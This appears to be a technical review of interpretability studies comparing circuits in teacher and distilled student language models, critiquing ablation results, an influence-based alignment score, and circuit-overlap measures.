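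A useful variant swaps only the attention pattern. The receiving head uses the other model's attention weights with its own values and output matrix, so the test works even if the two models use different coordinates. Ranawat reports that the attention patterns of the most influential heads transferred well between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. But a head like T-L7-H11 matters mainly for the information it copies, and its attention pattern could transfer perfectly even if the two heads copied different information.

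## What the comparisons of small models found

Haskins and Adams conclude that DistilGPT2 relies more heavily on fewer components than GPT-2 does, so losing one does more damage. Their main evidence comes from removing the paired heads on the numeral task.

### Removing the paired heads

Because the teacher figures in Haskins and Adams match drops from the pruned circuit, the table also gives the drops that Lan and colleagues measured in the intact teacher:

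| Job | Teacher, from the circuit | Teacher, from the intact model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar member detection | 27.83% (1.70) | 14.30% (0.87) | no counterpart |
| Numeral detection | 33.18% (2.03) | 13.10% (0.80) | 87.73% (3.29) |
| Numeral mover | 41.64% (2.55) | 47.21% (2.89) | 72.83% (2.73) |
| Successor | 34.94% (2.14) | 8.78% (0.54) | 77.57% (2.91) |

(The brackets give the same losses in units of logit difference, taking 6.11 and 3.75 as the intact scores. If a percentage refers to the circuit's own score instead, the loss in units is about a fifth smaller.)

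As a percentage of its starting score, the student's circuit loses 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as the teacher's, partly because the student starts from a lower score. In absolute units, the losses for the two mover heads are almost equal, at about 2.5 for the teacher and 2.7 for the student. The gap is widest for numeral detection, where the teacher loses 2.0 and the student loses 3.3.

The percentages still better indicate whether a model can do the task after losing a head. With the mover head removed, the odds in favour of the right numeral would still be about 25 to 1 in the otherwise intact teacher, but less than 3 to 1 in the student.

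Haskins and Adams don't make clear whether the student's figures come from the intact student or from its pruned circuit. Their definition of a drop doesn't settle this, because the teacher's figures don't fit that definition.

If they used the circuit for both models, the comparison is fair. But pruning may already have removed backups from both circuits, so we can't conclude from the figures that the intact student lacks them. If they used the intact student, the right comparison is with the intact teacher. In that case, the student loses nearly nine times as large a share as the teacher when both lack the successor head, and nearly seven times as large when both lack the numeral detector. For the mover the factor is only 1.5, and the teacher's absolute loss is slightly larger than the student's.

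The student depends on its detection and successor heads more than the teacher does, whichever procedure is used. A small experiment could test whether the student also lacks backups. Removing each of the three heads from the intact student, and then from its circuit, would take 600 runs on 100 prompts. If the student has backups like the teacher's, performance should drop much less in the intact model than in the circuit.

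Removing T-L1-H5 from the intact teacher lowers performance by 14.30%, more than removing T-L9-H1 does (8.78%). The student has a counterpart of T-L9-H1 but not of T-L1-H5, so the ablations also give little support to the idea that T-L1-H5 has no counterpart because it wasn't crucial.

### Averages over every component

Haskins and Adams also removed every head and MLP in turn, in three pairs of models. These figures must come from the intact models, because they include components that no circuit contains. Multiplying each mean by the number of components gives the summed drop:

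| Pair | Components | Mean drop, teacher | Mean drop, student | Summed drop, teacher | Summed drop, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT2 | 156 / 78 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 477 | 955 |
| BERT / DistilBERT | 156 / 78 | 6.26% | 16.89% | 977 | 1,317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Minitron | 1,056 / 528 | 0.84% | 2.20% | 887 | 1,162 |

The student's mean is 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6 times the teacher's. But halving the number of components can by itself double the mean. If a teacher has 156 components that contribute equally and additively, removing any one of them lowers the total by 0.64%. In a student with 78 such components, removing one lowers the total by 1.28%. The student's mean is then twice as high, even though neither model has backups or depends on some components more than others.

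The sums allow for this, and they differ by factors of only 2.0, 1.35 and 1.3. The sums can far exceed 100% because components also work in sequence. If two heads each supply half of the score, their drops add up to 100%. If one head depends on the other's output and the score depends on both, removing either one eliminates the whole score, and the sum is 200%. If the two heads are interchangeable, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and the sum is zero.

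A higher sum therefore suggests longer chains or fewer backups. A six-layer student is unlikely to have longer chains than its twelve-layer teacher, so the doubling in the GPT-2 pair is fairly good evidence that DistilGPT2 has fewer backups. The evidence from the other two pairs is much weaker.

The mean is still the right figure for estimating the expected damage when one random component fails, even though the student's mean is higher partly because it has fewer components. The sum is the better measure for judging whether distillation reorganised the computation, because there the difference in component count matters.

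The models' different starting scores also affect the summed drops. On the 384 prompts that Haskins and Adams used here, the logit difference was 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.92 for DistilGPT2. Converted from percentages to logits, their summed drops are about 29 and 37, a factor of 1.3. On numerals, Minitron scored higher than Llama (4.87 against 4.18), so the conversion widens the gap between them. Their sums become about 57 for Minitron and 37 for Llama, a factor of 1.5. The Llama pair therefore has the larger difference in logits, although the GPT-2 pair has the larger difference in percentages.

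The conversion fails for the BERT pair. DistilBERT had a logit difference of −0.17 on a set of 384 numeral prompts. If its mean drop of 16.89% comes from the same prompts, the drop is a percentage of a negative score and has no clear meaning.

### Fewer parts, or more critical ones?

None of these figures measures how many parts a model depends on. One that does is the effective number of components:

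$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_c d_c\right)^2}{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the drop from removing component $c$. Four components with equal drops give 4. If one has a drop of 97% and the other three have drops of 1% each, the result is about 1.1.

Haskins and Adams don't list the individual drops for the GPT-2 pair, but the 95% confidence intervals around the two means allow a rough estimate of the effective number of components. The intervals are 1.7% to 4.7% for the teacher and 6.4% to 18.8% for the student. They seem to reflect the spread among components, because the teacher's interval is about as wide as Lan and colleagues' individual drops would produce. If so, the effective number is about 15 in the teacher and 13 in the student, and DistilGPT2 would depend on nearly as many components as GPT-2 does, with each mattering more.

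The results for the larger pair are similar and involve less guesswork. Two components in Llama, the teacher, and eight in Minitron, the student, each lower the score by at least 20% when removed. Llama's two are MLPs 0 and 1, which are also among Minitron's eight. Minitron's other six are three MLPs and three heads, all in its last three layers. The eight account for 547 of Minitron's 1,162 points. Its remaining 520 components account for 615, slightly less than the 687 from Llama's remaining 1,054. So Minitron's greater dependence comes entirely from the six components near the output.

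Most of the difference disappears at a lower cut-off. Haskins and Adams report that 2.27% of Minitron's components and 0.95% of Llama's cause a drop of more than 10%, which corresponds to 12 and 10 components. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the shares are 1.89% and 0.66%, or 10 and 7 components. The shares make the student look more than twice as fragile as the teacher, mostly because it has half as many components.

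Haskins and Adams also relate fragility to compression. They divide the gap between the two means by the share of parameters removed, and estimate that removing another 10% of the parameters raises the mean drop by 0.27 to 2.69 percentage points. This estimate depends on the gap growing in proportion to compression, but the most compressed student has the smallest gap. The three students have 34%, 39% and 50% fewer parameters than their teachers, and the gaps are 9.18, 10.62 and 1.36 points respectively. Llama's means are low partly because it has so many components, which makes them a poor basis for comparing families.

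The data also can't separate the effects of distillation from those of size. A six-layer model trained on ordinary text without a teacher might depend just as heavily on individual heads. Haskins and Adams suggest that students will also be less robust to unfamiliar inputs, but they tested only ablation. A model that fails when a researcher removes a head can still handle unusual prompts, because the prompts leave all its components working.

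### The MLPs: merged, dropped or changed

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student has merged teacher MLPs 9 and 10 into its own MLP 4. Student MLP 4 resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.634 and 0.687), and the correct numeral emerges at about these layers in each model.

Whether two similarities like these indicate a merger depends on how similar the teacher's two MLPs are to each other. Treat each MLP's activation as a single vector. Let $a$ and $b$ be the student's cosines with the two teacher vectors, and $\rho$ the cosine between the teacher vectors themselves. The share of the student vector's squared length that the two together can account for is

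$$R^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\rho}{1 - \rho^2}$$

MLP 10 alone accounts for $b^2$, or 47%. If $\rho = 0$, the two together account for 87%, so the student's MLP would contain a distinct part of each. If $\rho = 0.9$, they account for 47%, and MLP 9 adds nothing that MLP 10 doesn't already supply. The published similarities are all between teacher and student, so $\rho$ is unknown. (They are also averages over tokens, which makes the calculation approximate.)

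MLP 10 may not compute the next numeral. In the logit lens results of Lan and colleagues, the next numeral is already the top token after layer 9. Removing MLP 10 from the intact teacher lowers performance by 32.71%, compared with 71.33% for MLP 9. MLP 10 clearly helps, but it may only strengthen an answer that is already there.

The student may divide the teacher's computation differently on the greater-than task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component's output directly raises the probability of a correct year. The largest contributions came from T-L9-H1 and MLPs 9 and 10 in the teacher, and from S-L4-H1 and MLPs 4 and 5 in the student, so the student's MLP 5 may do some of what MLP 10 does in the teacher. To test whether the student's MLP 4 combines the teacher's MLPs 9 and 10, a researcher could substitute it for MLP 9, for MLP 10 and then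 for both, and compare each result with ablating the same MLPs.

Haskins and Adams also found that ablating the teacher's MLP 8 raises the logit difference by 0.146, because this MLP pushes the output towards the last numeral in the prompt. The student's MLPs 3 and 4 resemble it only weakly (similarity scores of 0.240 and 0.360), so Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour.

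Lan and colleagues got the opposite result. When they removed MLP 8 from the intact teacher, the logit difference fell by 25.19%, or about 1.5 units. Both measurements could be right if Haskins and Adams measured only the MLP's direct effect on the output, as their layer-by-layer method suggests. MLP 8 might lower the score slightly by raising the logit of the last numeral, but also give MLP 9 the numeral it has to increase. In that case MLP 8 is useful to the teacher, and other components in the student would have to compensate for its absence.

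The third finding is that the last MLPs in the two networks, teacher MLP 11 and student MLP 5, have similar activations at most tokens (an average cosine of 0.721) but not at the first, where the cosine is −0.302. Haskins and Adams suggest that this could hurt the student on tasks that depend heavily on the first token. However, no attention head comes after the last MLP to carry information to another position, so this MLP's output at the first token affects only the prediction of the second.

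### Greater-than

In a preprint, Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on 1,000 greater-than prompts. The student put a total probability of 0.750 on correct endings, compared with the teacher's 0.855. Their headline figure, that the student keeps 87.7% of the teacher's performance, is the ratio of these two probabilities. The student's accuracy was 87.3% and the teacher's was 94.0%.

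Dividing the raw probabilities slightly overstates the student's performance, because a model with no information about the starting year still puts some probability on correct endings. The paper gives 0.547 as the gap between clean and corrupted prompts and uses it for both models. If this is the teacher's gap, the teacher scored about 0.31 on corrupted prompts. The student's 0.750 is then 81% of the way from there to the teacher's clean score. That is still a strong result, better than the student's result on any other task except numerals.

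The evidence for how the student does it is weaker. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved the teacher's comparison head, T-L9-H1, into S-L4-H1. They base this on the average correlation between the two heads' attention patterns, which is 0.945 (the median is 0.981). But the average cosine for all pairs of heads at matching depths is 0.894, which suggests that high correlations are common between these two models, although cosine is a different measure and was computed on different text.

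The paper also says that both heads consistently attend to the last two digits of the starting year, but in four of its five examples they give these digits less than a quarter of their attention. All five years end in 02 to 06, so at least 93 of the 100 possible endings are correct, and a model hardly needs to compare the years. Years ending in 60 or 80 would be a better test.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not patch S-L4-H1, and they acknowledge that a full account would need to trace the path from the heads that encode the year to the comparison. Still, direct logit attribution supports the pairing independently of the attention patterns. The two heads are also the successor heads on numerals, which suggests that both models use one mechanism for several tasks involving ordered numbers.

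### Indirect object identification

On this task, the student gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 35.2% of the prompts in Faumi and Sumanathilaka, and the teacher did so on 94.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student tends to favour the wrong name, which occurs twice. The tendency is mild, as the student's average logit difference of −0.467 makes the wrong name about 1.6 times as likely as the right one. The standard deviation across prompts was 1.335. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student may just favour names it has seen more often.

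To copy the correct name, a name mover has to attend to it from the final position. Faumi and Sumanathilaka scored heads on this by subtracting the attention to the repeated name from the attention to the correct one:

$$\text{NM} = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{correct}} A_{\text{last},i} \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{repeated}} A_{\text{last},j}\right]$$

They then looked for a student counterpart to each of five name movers in the teacher and calculated how much of the teacher head's score each counterpart preserved. The closest match, between T-L11-H2 and S-L1-H6, had a correlation of 0.78, but its preservation score is undefined in the results. The next closest, between T-L10-H6 and S-L1-H6, had a correlation of 0.65 and a preservation score of −21.3%, meaning the student's head attends more to the repeated name despite the similar pattern.

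Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that no name mover survived, but they searched only the 20 student components with the largest direct contributions to the answer. The largest contribution of any student layer was 0.0168, compared with 2.74 in the teacher, so differences close to zero determined which components were included. The search could easily have missed a head that attends to the right name too weakly to have much effect. All five matches were in the student's first two layers, where a head could hardly use the results of the earlier steps in the circuit.

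Haskins and Adams found a more plausible candidate, S-L5-H2, in the student's last layer. Its attention pattern is similar in structure to that of the name mover T-L9-H9, but it attends much less to the correct name. They call the match loose and suggest that this weakness probably contributes to the student's failure. They also found a previous-token head almost identical to the teacher's, and an induction head with the right pattern but much weaker attention.

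The two studies are therefore compatible. The student may have the remains of a name mover that no longer works. The problem could also be in other heads. In the teacher, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but Haskins and Adams did not look for these heads in the student. If they are missing, even a working name mover would divide its attention between the two names. To test this, a researcher could force S-L5-H2 to attend to the correct name and see whether the logit difference becomes positive. If it does, the head can still copy names and the problem is in the heads that direct it.

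### Heads ruled out by their layer number

Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not look for S-inhibition heads in the student either. They treated every teacher head in layers 6 to 11 as absent because the student has only layers 0 to 5. That excluded 19 of the 26 heads in their circuit table, including all the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

A teacher head's layer number is a poor guide to whether the student has that head. The paper itself says that the student started with every other teacher layer. If Hugging Face's script correctly identifies those layers, the student had copies of 11 of the 19 excluded heads before training, including two of the four S-inhibition heads and three of the five name movers. The greater-than result also contradicts the rule, since it places T-L9-H1, another head from the excluded layers, in the student's layer 4.

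The rule also affects the seven heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat as available. They patched the student heads that have the same layer and head numbers as these teacher heads and found almost no recovery. Only the two student heads in layer 0 would have started as copies of the teacher heads they were matched with. For example, the test of the previous-token head T-L4-H11 used S-L4-H11, whereas Haskins and Adams found its counterpart at S-L2-H11. The lack of recovery is therefore weak evidence that the student lacks the early steps of the circuit.

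From these two tasks, Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. They call this a candidate explanation that needs testing on other models. Number words are difficult to explain this way. Although GPT-2's number-word circuit contains 13 of the 14 heads in its numeral circuit and lies in the same range of layers, DistilGPT2 does well on numerals and fails on number words. A simple loss of late layers does not explain the pronoun task either, because Ranawat found that its circuit largely survived even though the two matched teacher heads are in layers 10 and 11.

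Depth could still be part of the explanation. Indirect object identification takes several steps in sequence, and a student that has lost one of them may not have a spare layer to rebuild it in. Training students of different depths from the same teacher would show whether the ability returns when the student has enough layers.

### BERT and DistilBERT

Haskins and Adams repeated part of the numeral study on BERT and DistilBERT, which have logit differences of only 1.17 and 0.49 on 100 prompts. The drops, with the losses in units again in brackets, were:

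| Job or component | Teacher | Student | Drop in teacher | Drop in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral detection | T-L4-H2 | S-L1-H9 | 6.57% (0.08) | 100.00% (0.49) |
| Numeral mover | T-L4-H0 | S-L0-H0 | 10.83% (0.13) | 44.34% (0.22) |
| MLP pair | MLP 6 | MLP 2 | 84.35% (0.98) | 100.00% (0.49) |
| MLP pair | MLP 11 | MLP 5 | 76.68% (0.89) | 4.98% (0.02) |

The two pairs of heads match the GPT-2 results. But the student's numeral detection head attends only to the numeral immediately before, while the teacher's attends to all the earlier ones. The student's head also seems to record which words are nearby. Haskins and Adams suggest that this could explain why the student depends on the head so completely. If so, the 100% drop doesn't measure how much the student relies on numeral detection alone.

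In GPT-2, the detector head comes first and the mover head passes on the detector's output. In DistilBERT, the mover is in layer 0 and the detector in layer 1, so the mover can't use the detector's output. In BERT, both are in layer 4 and work in parallel. The labels describe similar attention patterns in GPT-2 and the BERT models, but the components must combine differently.

Removing the student's MLP 2 causes a larger percentage drop than removing its teacher counterpart, MLP 6, but only half the loss in absolute units. The last pair, teacher MLP 11 and student MLP 5, reverses the trend on both measures. BERT loses most of its ability on numerals without MLP 11, while DistilBERT loses almost nothing without MLP 5. Haskins and Adams take this as a sign that the two models solve the task by different methods. Yet the activations of these two MLPs have a cosine similarity of 0.928, higher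 than the 0.842 for MLPs 6 and 2, so two models can depend to different degrees on MLPs whose activations closely match.

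## Scoring the match with one number

The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT have very similar activations, but removing them does far more damage to BERT than to DistilBERT. A score based only on similarity would miss this difference. Haskins and Adams therefore combine similarity with importance in an alignment score, a single number that measures how closely two models' components match on a task.

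### The formula

The calculation begins by ablating each component $c$ and recording the change $\Delta_c$ in the logit difference. Dividing by the largest change in the same model gives the component's influence:

$$I_c = \frac{|\Delta_c|}{\max_k |\Delta_k|}$$

(The absolute values are an assumption. Some ablations raise the logit difference, and the influences are meant to lie between 0 and 1.) Each teacher component then gets its nearest neighbour in the student as a partner, with similarity $S_i$. The score is the average over all the pairs $\mathcal{M}$:

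$$A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} S_i\,\big(1 - |I_S^i - I_T^i|\big)$$

$I_S^i$ and $I_T^i$ are the influences of the student and teacher components in pair $i$. The pair contributes its full similarity if the two influences are equal, and nothing if one is 1 and the other is 0.

Dividing by the largest change makes models of different sizes comparable but hides how large the effects are. Suppose the most important head changes the logit difference by 3 in the teacher and by 0.1 in the student. Both heads have an influence of 1, so they count as equally important in the formula.

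### How unimportant components dominate

GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, so the average has 156 terms. Suppose only two pairs matter for the task, and both match badly:

| Pair | Similarity | Teacher influence | Student influence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

These two pairs average 0.175. Now suppose that the other 154 pairs have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95. Each contributes 0.95, and the score is

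$$A = \frac{0.15 + 0.20 + 154 \times 0.95}{156} = 0.94$$

If the two important pairs had matched perfectly, the score would have been 0.95. So the only components that affect the answer have little effect on the score.

The formula doesn't give influential components more weight, although the paper's abstract describes the score as "influence-weighted". Influence enters only through the difference between the teacher component's influence and the student component's, which is zero when neither affects the task.

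The last MLPs of the BERT models are a real example of this effect. If the largest drops in the two models are 84.35% and 100%, these MLPs' drops of 76.68% and 4.98% give influences of 0.91 and 0.05. With the published cosine of 0.928 as the similarity, the pair contributes 0.13 instead of 0.93. This difference in influence is some of the best evidence that the two models do the task differently, but it lowers the score by only 0.005.

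Haskins and Adams also discuss restricting the score to the most influential components. In the example with two important pairs, the result depends heavily on how many pairs the researcher includes:

| Pairs included | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 most influential | 0.175 |
| 10 most influential | 0.795 |
| 20 most influential | 0.873 |
| All 156 | 0.940 |

The list should include the top components of both models, because a list based on the teacher alone could omit a component that only the student depends on. Weighting the pairs avoids having to choose a number:

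$$A_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, S_i\,(1 - |I_S^i - I_T^i|)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max(I_S^i,\ I_T^i)$$

This gives 0.175 in the example, because the 154 irrelevant pairs have no weight.

### The noise test

Haskins and Adams added random noise to DistilGPT2's activations on the numeral task to check that the score falls when a student becomes less like its teacher. They raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and used five random seeds at each level. The score fell as the noise increased, then levelled off near 0.2. They suggest that the student is behaving randomly by then, and that the remaining score comes from some structure in the activations or general preferences for certain tokens. Nearest-neighbour matching may also contribute, since it pairs each teacher head with the most similar of 72 student heads, and the best of 72 unrelated heads will usually have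 a similarity above zero.

The test rules out a score that ignores the student's activations. But noise throughout the network makes every component less similar, including the 154 that don't matter in the example, and distillation is unlikely to do that. A harder test would disable only S-L4-H1 and the student's other important heads. The student would lose most of its ability on numerals, and a useful score should fall sharply.

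### Scores for each pair and task

The main results, with the logit differences that Haskins and Adams report for the same models and tasks, are:

| Models | Task | Alignment score | Logit difference, first model | Logit difference, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B / Minitron | Numerals | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT2 | Numerals | 0.945 | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| BERT / DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.887 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
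| GPT-2 / DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.765 | 6.11 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Minitron | SimpleQA | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT2 | Indirect object identification | 0.918 | 3.26 | −0.29 |

DistilBERT is not GPT-2's student, so the fourth row is a useful control. Its score is the lowest, as it should be, but 0.765 is surprisingly high. No pair can contribute more than its similarity, so the average similarity must be at least 0.765. But the two models learned separately, so cosines between their heads' outputs should be close to zero. Haskins and Adams say they compare "mean activation matrices". If these are attention patterns, the high score is easier to explain, because their entries are never negative and refer to token positions in any model. The score would then not measure the heads' outputs.

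Whatever the cause, two models with no teacher–student relationship can score 0.765, so a score of 0.9 is much less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

On indirect object identification, DistilGPT2 is slightly more likely to predict the wrong name than the right one, yet its match score is only 0.027 lower than on numerals. In the 2025 version of the paper, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.944 on SimpleQA, which neither model could do, and 0.936 on numerals, which both could. Haskins and Adams suggest that models fall back on similar general-purpose circuits when they can't produce the answer. They conclude that a performance gap is a poor guide to how similar two models are internally.

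That is possible, but a score dominated by irrelevant components would also change little across tasks. Scoring only the influential components would help distinguish the two explanations. If the models use the same fallback circuit on SimpleQA, their most influential components should match well there too.

### Changing the normalisation and the matching

Haskins and Adams recalculated the numeral scores with three ways of normalising influence and three ways of matching components. For normalising, "max" divides by the largest change, as described above, $\ell_1$ divides by the sum of all the changes, and $\ell_2$ divides by the square root of the sum of their squares. For matching, "greedy" uses the nearest neighbour, "Hungarian" uses an algorithm that assigns components one-to-one, and "soft" spreads each teacher component's match over five student components. The baseline is max with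 greedy matching.

| Models | Matching | Max | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama pair | Greedy | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.960 |
| Llama pair | Hungarian | 0.943 | 0.966 | 0.955 |
| Llama pair | Soft | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 pair | Greedy | 0.865 | 0.937 | 0.918 |
| GPT-2 pair | Hungarian | 0.893 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| GPT-2 pair | Soft | 0.812 | 0.893 | 0.875 |
| BERT pair | Greedy | 0.809 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
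| BERT pair | Hungarian | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| BERT pair | Soft | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.764 |

The Llama pair ranks first and the BERT pair last under all nine combinations, so the ranking doesn't depend on these choices. But there are only three pairs to rank, and every combination uses the same models and task. The scores are less stable than the ranking. The GPT-2 pair's score ranges from 0.812 to 0.948, a wider spread than the gap between the Llama and BERT pairs in the main results.

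The $\ell_1$ column helps explain the stable ranking. Under $\ell_1$, a component's influence is its share of the total, which averages 1/156 in GPT-2 and 1/78 in DistilGPT2. The gaps between such small numbers are tiny, so the score nearly equals the average similarity. The three pairs rank in the same order on similarity alone as on the full score, and influence only changes the distances between them.

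One-to-one matching usually gives a higher score than greedy matching, even though it can give a teacher component a worse partner. This is probably because it leaves half of the teacher's components unpaired, and the average excludes them. A student could lose the functions of those components without directly affecting its score.

The soft rows suggest that similarity barely distinguishes a component's partner from the other close candidates. If the weights come from a softmax of the similarities at the stated temperature of 1, a component with a similarity of 0.95 gets only 1.2 times the weight of one with 0.75. The soft score is then close to a plain average over the five closest student components. With $\ell_1$ normalisation, the GPT-2 pair's score falls only from 0.937 to 0.893 under soft matching, so a typical teacher component must be almost as similar to those five components as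 to the closest one.

### Two baselines for the same models

The baseline in this table uses the same normalisation and matching as the main results, so it should reproduce them. But it gives 0.865 instead of 0.945 for the GPT-2 pair, 0.809 instead of 0.887 for the BERT pair, and 0.938 instead of 0.978 for the Llama pair. Haskins and Adams do not explain the difference.

The discrepancy may arise because the table used 100 prompts and the main results used a different number. That alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the 2025 version also used 100 prompts and reported 0.936 for the GPT-2 pair.

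Different influence values can't explain the whole difference either, because the score can never exceed the average similarity. For the BERT pair, the $\ell_1$ score of 0.831 means the average similarity was at most about 0.85, provided the matching uses the student's components about equally often, but the main result is 0.887. For the Llama pair, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.969, and the main result is 0.978. The similarities must therefore have been higher in the main results for at least these two pairs. Haskins and Adams may have changed the prompts, the token positions or the activations they compared. Running both calculations on one fixed set of prompts would help find the cause.

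Until someone does, a small difference between two published scores means little, because the unexplained change in the GPT-2 pair's score (0.080) is larger than the difference between the GPT-2 and BERT pairs in the main results (0.058).

### What CKA and overlap leave out

Haskins and Adams argue that their score detects changes in critical circuits better than CKA, because CKA measures overall similarity without regard to the task. CKA does have this weakness, since two layers can arrange their inputs in nearly the same way but differ in a small part of the activation that decides between 4 and 5. But the alignment score has a similar weakness when it averages over every component, and CKA has the advantage of working without shared coordinates.

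Overlap measures compare circuits instead of activations. The usual one is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. Using it between two models requires pairing their components first, and a difference in circuit size lowers the score. If the teacher's circuit has 14 heads, the student's has 7, and each student head has its own counterpart in the teacher's circuit, the overlap is only 7/14, or 0.5.

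A directed measure is more informative here:

$$\text{containment}(C_S \text{ in } C_T) = \frac{|C_S \cap C_T|}{|C_S|}$$

Containment is 1 in this example and 0.5 in the other direction, as expected if the student had kept half of the teacher's circuit and added nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used containment for this reason in their copying study. They found that the circuits for rare words contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The rare-word circuits also worked better on common words than the common-word circuits did on rare words, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

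Overlap also ignores what the parts do, so low overlap doesn't mean that two circuits work differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task in the same model had an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66 in their top edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with as little overlap as possible. They found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit answered every prompt correctly with all other edges set to zero.

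These two circuits came from the same model, yet they overlap by only 4.1%. A researcher who found that little overlap between a teacher and its student would probably conclude that distillation had replaced the mechanism, and could be wrong. However, the search optimised for difference, so it may have found ways of doing the task that GPT-2 doesn't normally use. Circuits found by ordinary searches would usually overlap more.

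A noise baseline makes overlap easier to interpret. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits found on two halves of the same task's data. In Gemma-3-12B, these circuits overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks, so sampling noise had not produced the overlap between tasks. The alignment score needs a similar baseline, which researchers could get by scoring the teacher against itself on two halves of the prompts, and then against the untrained student.

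### Choosing among students

Haskins and Adams propose using the score to help choose between student networks. Two students may perform equally well on a test but compute their answers differently, and the one that uses the teacher's method should behave more like the teacher on new inputs. With a score that needs no hand-drawn circuit, finding that student would take little work.

The published results don't test this, because they compare students of different teachers, while someone choosing a student would normally have several from the same teacher. Haskins and Adams point out that the Llama pair has both the highest alignment score and the smallest gap in robustness to ablation, but they also acknowledge that the score rises by construction when the two models' ablation effects are more alike. The two measures therefore agree partly because both are calculated from ablation drops.

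A proper test would use perhaps 20 students of one teacher, trained with different seeds, starting layers and loss terms. The researcher would score them all on the same prompts and measure how often each agrees with the teacher on a different kind of prompt, such as numerals in unfamiliar sentences. The score would be useful if it predicted that agreement better than ordinary accuracy did. With 20 students, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. Some students should start from random weights, because a score based on cosines may favour students that inherited the teacher's coordinates, whether or not they behave more like it.

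Haskins and Adams also suggest adding the score to the training loss, to discourage students from learning shortcuts. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) does something similar, but only for heads in the circuit. It pairs teacher and student heads by how much ablating them matters, then trains the student to make the paired heads' representations similar, as measured by CKA. These students did better at tracking objects and reasoning about other people's beliefs than students trained only on the teacher's outputs. If the alignment score were part of the loss, a student could improve it mostly by matching components that don't affect the task, since they make up most of the average. The score would also stop being independent evidence about that student, so the researcher would need a different test, such as swapping heads between the two models.

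## When the full circuit is too large to draw

Haskins and Adams could compare Llama-3.1-8B with its student Minitron without drawing either model's circuit, because the alignment score doesn't require a circuit diagram. Researchers who study models of this size use other kinds of evidence, each of which omits some of what a diagram with separate query, key and value inputs would show.

### Where diagrams stop

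The number of runs needed to test every component grows in proportion to the number of components, but the number needed to test every edge grows with the square of the number of components. Llama-2-7B has about seven times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many possible edges, or about 1.6 million. Each run also takes over 50 times as much computation, because the model has that many more parameters. Testing every edge would therefore take well over 2,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small.

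Gradient methods such as EAP-IG avoid most of this computation, but someone still has to read the resulting circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges would have about 325 arrows in GPT-2 and 16,000 in Llama-2-7B.

Lan and colleagues found circuits of 80 to 100 nodes in Llama-2-7B for numerals, number words and months, and left them out of the paper because they were too large. Their prompts were simpler than those for GPT-2, with no other words between the members of the sequence. The numeral circuit has 86 heads, which could have up to about 11,000 edges among them.

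The paper describes three heads instead of drawing a diagram. Head 25 of layer 5 detects members of a sequence when they are in order, as T-L4-H4 does in GPT-2. Head 17 of layer 20 attends to the last member and has a successor score of 33.3%, compared with an average of 0.46% for the model's heads. The role of head 0 of layer 16 remained unclear. Removing these heads one at a time from the numeral circuit lowers performance by 29.24%, 56.78% and 27.02% respectively.

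Llama-2-7B has a sequence detector and a successor head, as GPT-2 does. In GPT-2's diagram, an arrow runs from the detector to the successor head, but nothing published shows whether Llama has the same connection. The heads can still be tested as a group. When Lan and colleagues ablated the heads of the numeral circuit, Llama failed on 96% of simple sequences, compared with 3% when they ablated 100 random heads.

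### Llama and Minitron, one component at a time

Minitron has 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Its developers kept the layers that lost the least accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to match the full model's output probabilities.

Haskins and Adams found eight components in Minitron whose removal lowers the logit difference on numerals by at least 20%:

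| Component removed from Minitron | Drop |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 | 100% |
| MLP 1 | 100% |
| MLP 15 | 80.61% |
| S-L15-H22 | 74.35% |
| S-L13-H27 | 64.48% |
| MLP 14 | 47.06% |
| S-L14-H1 | 45.64% |
| MLP 13 | 35.30% |

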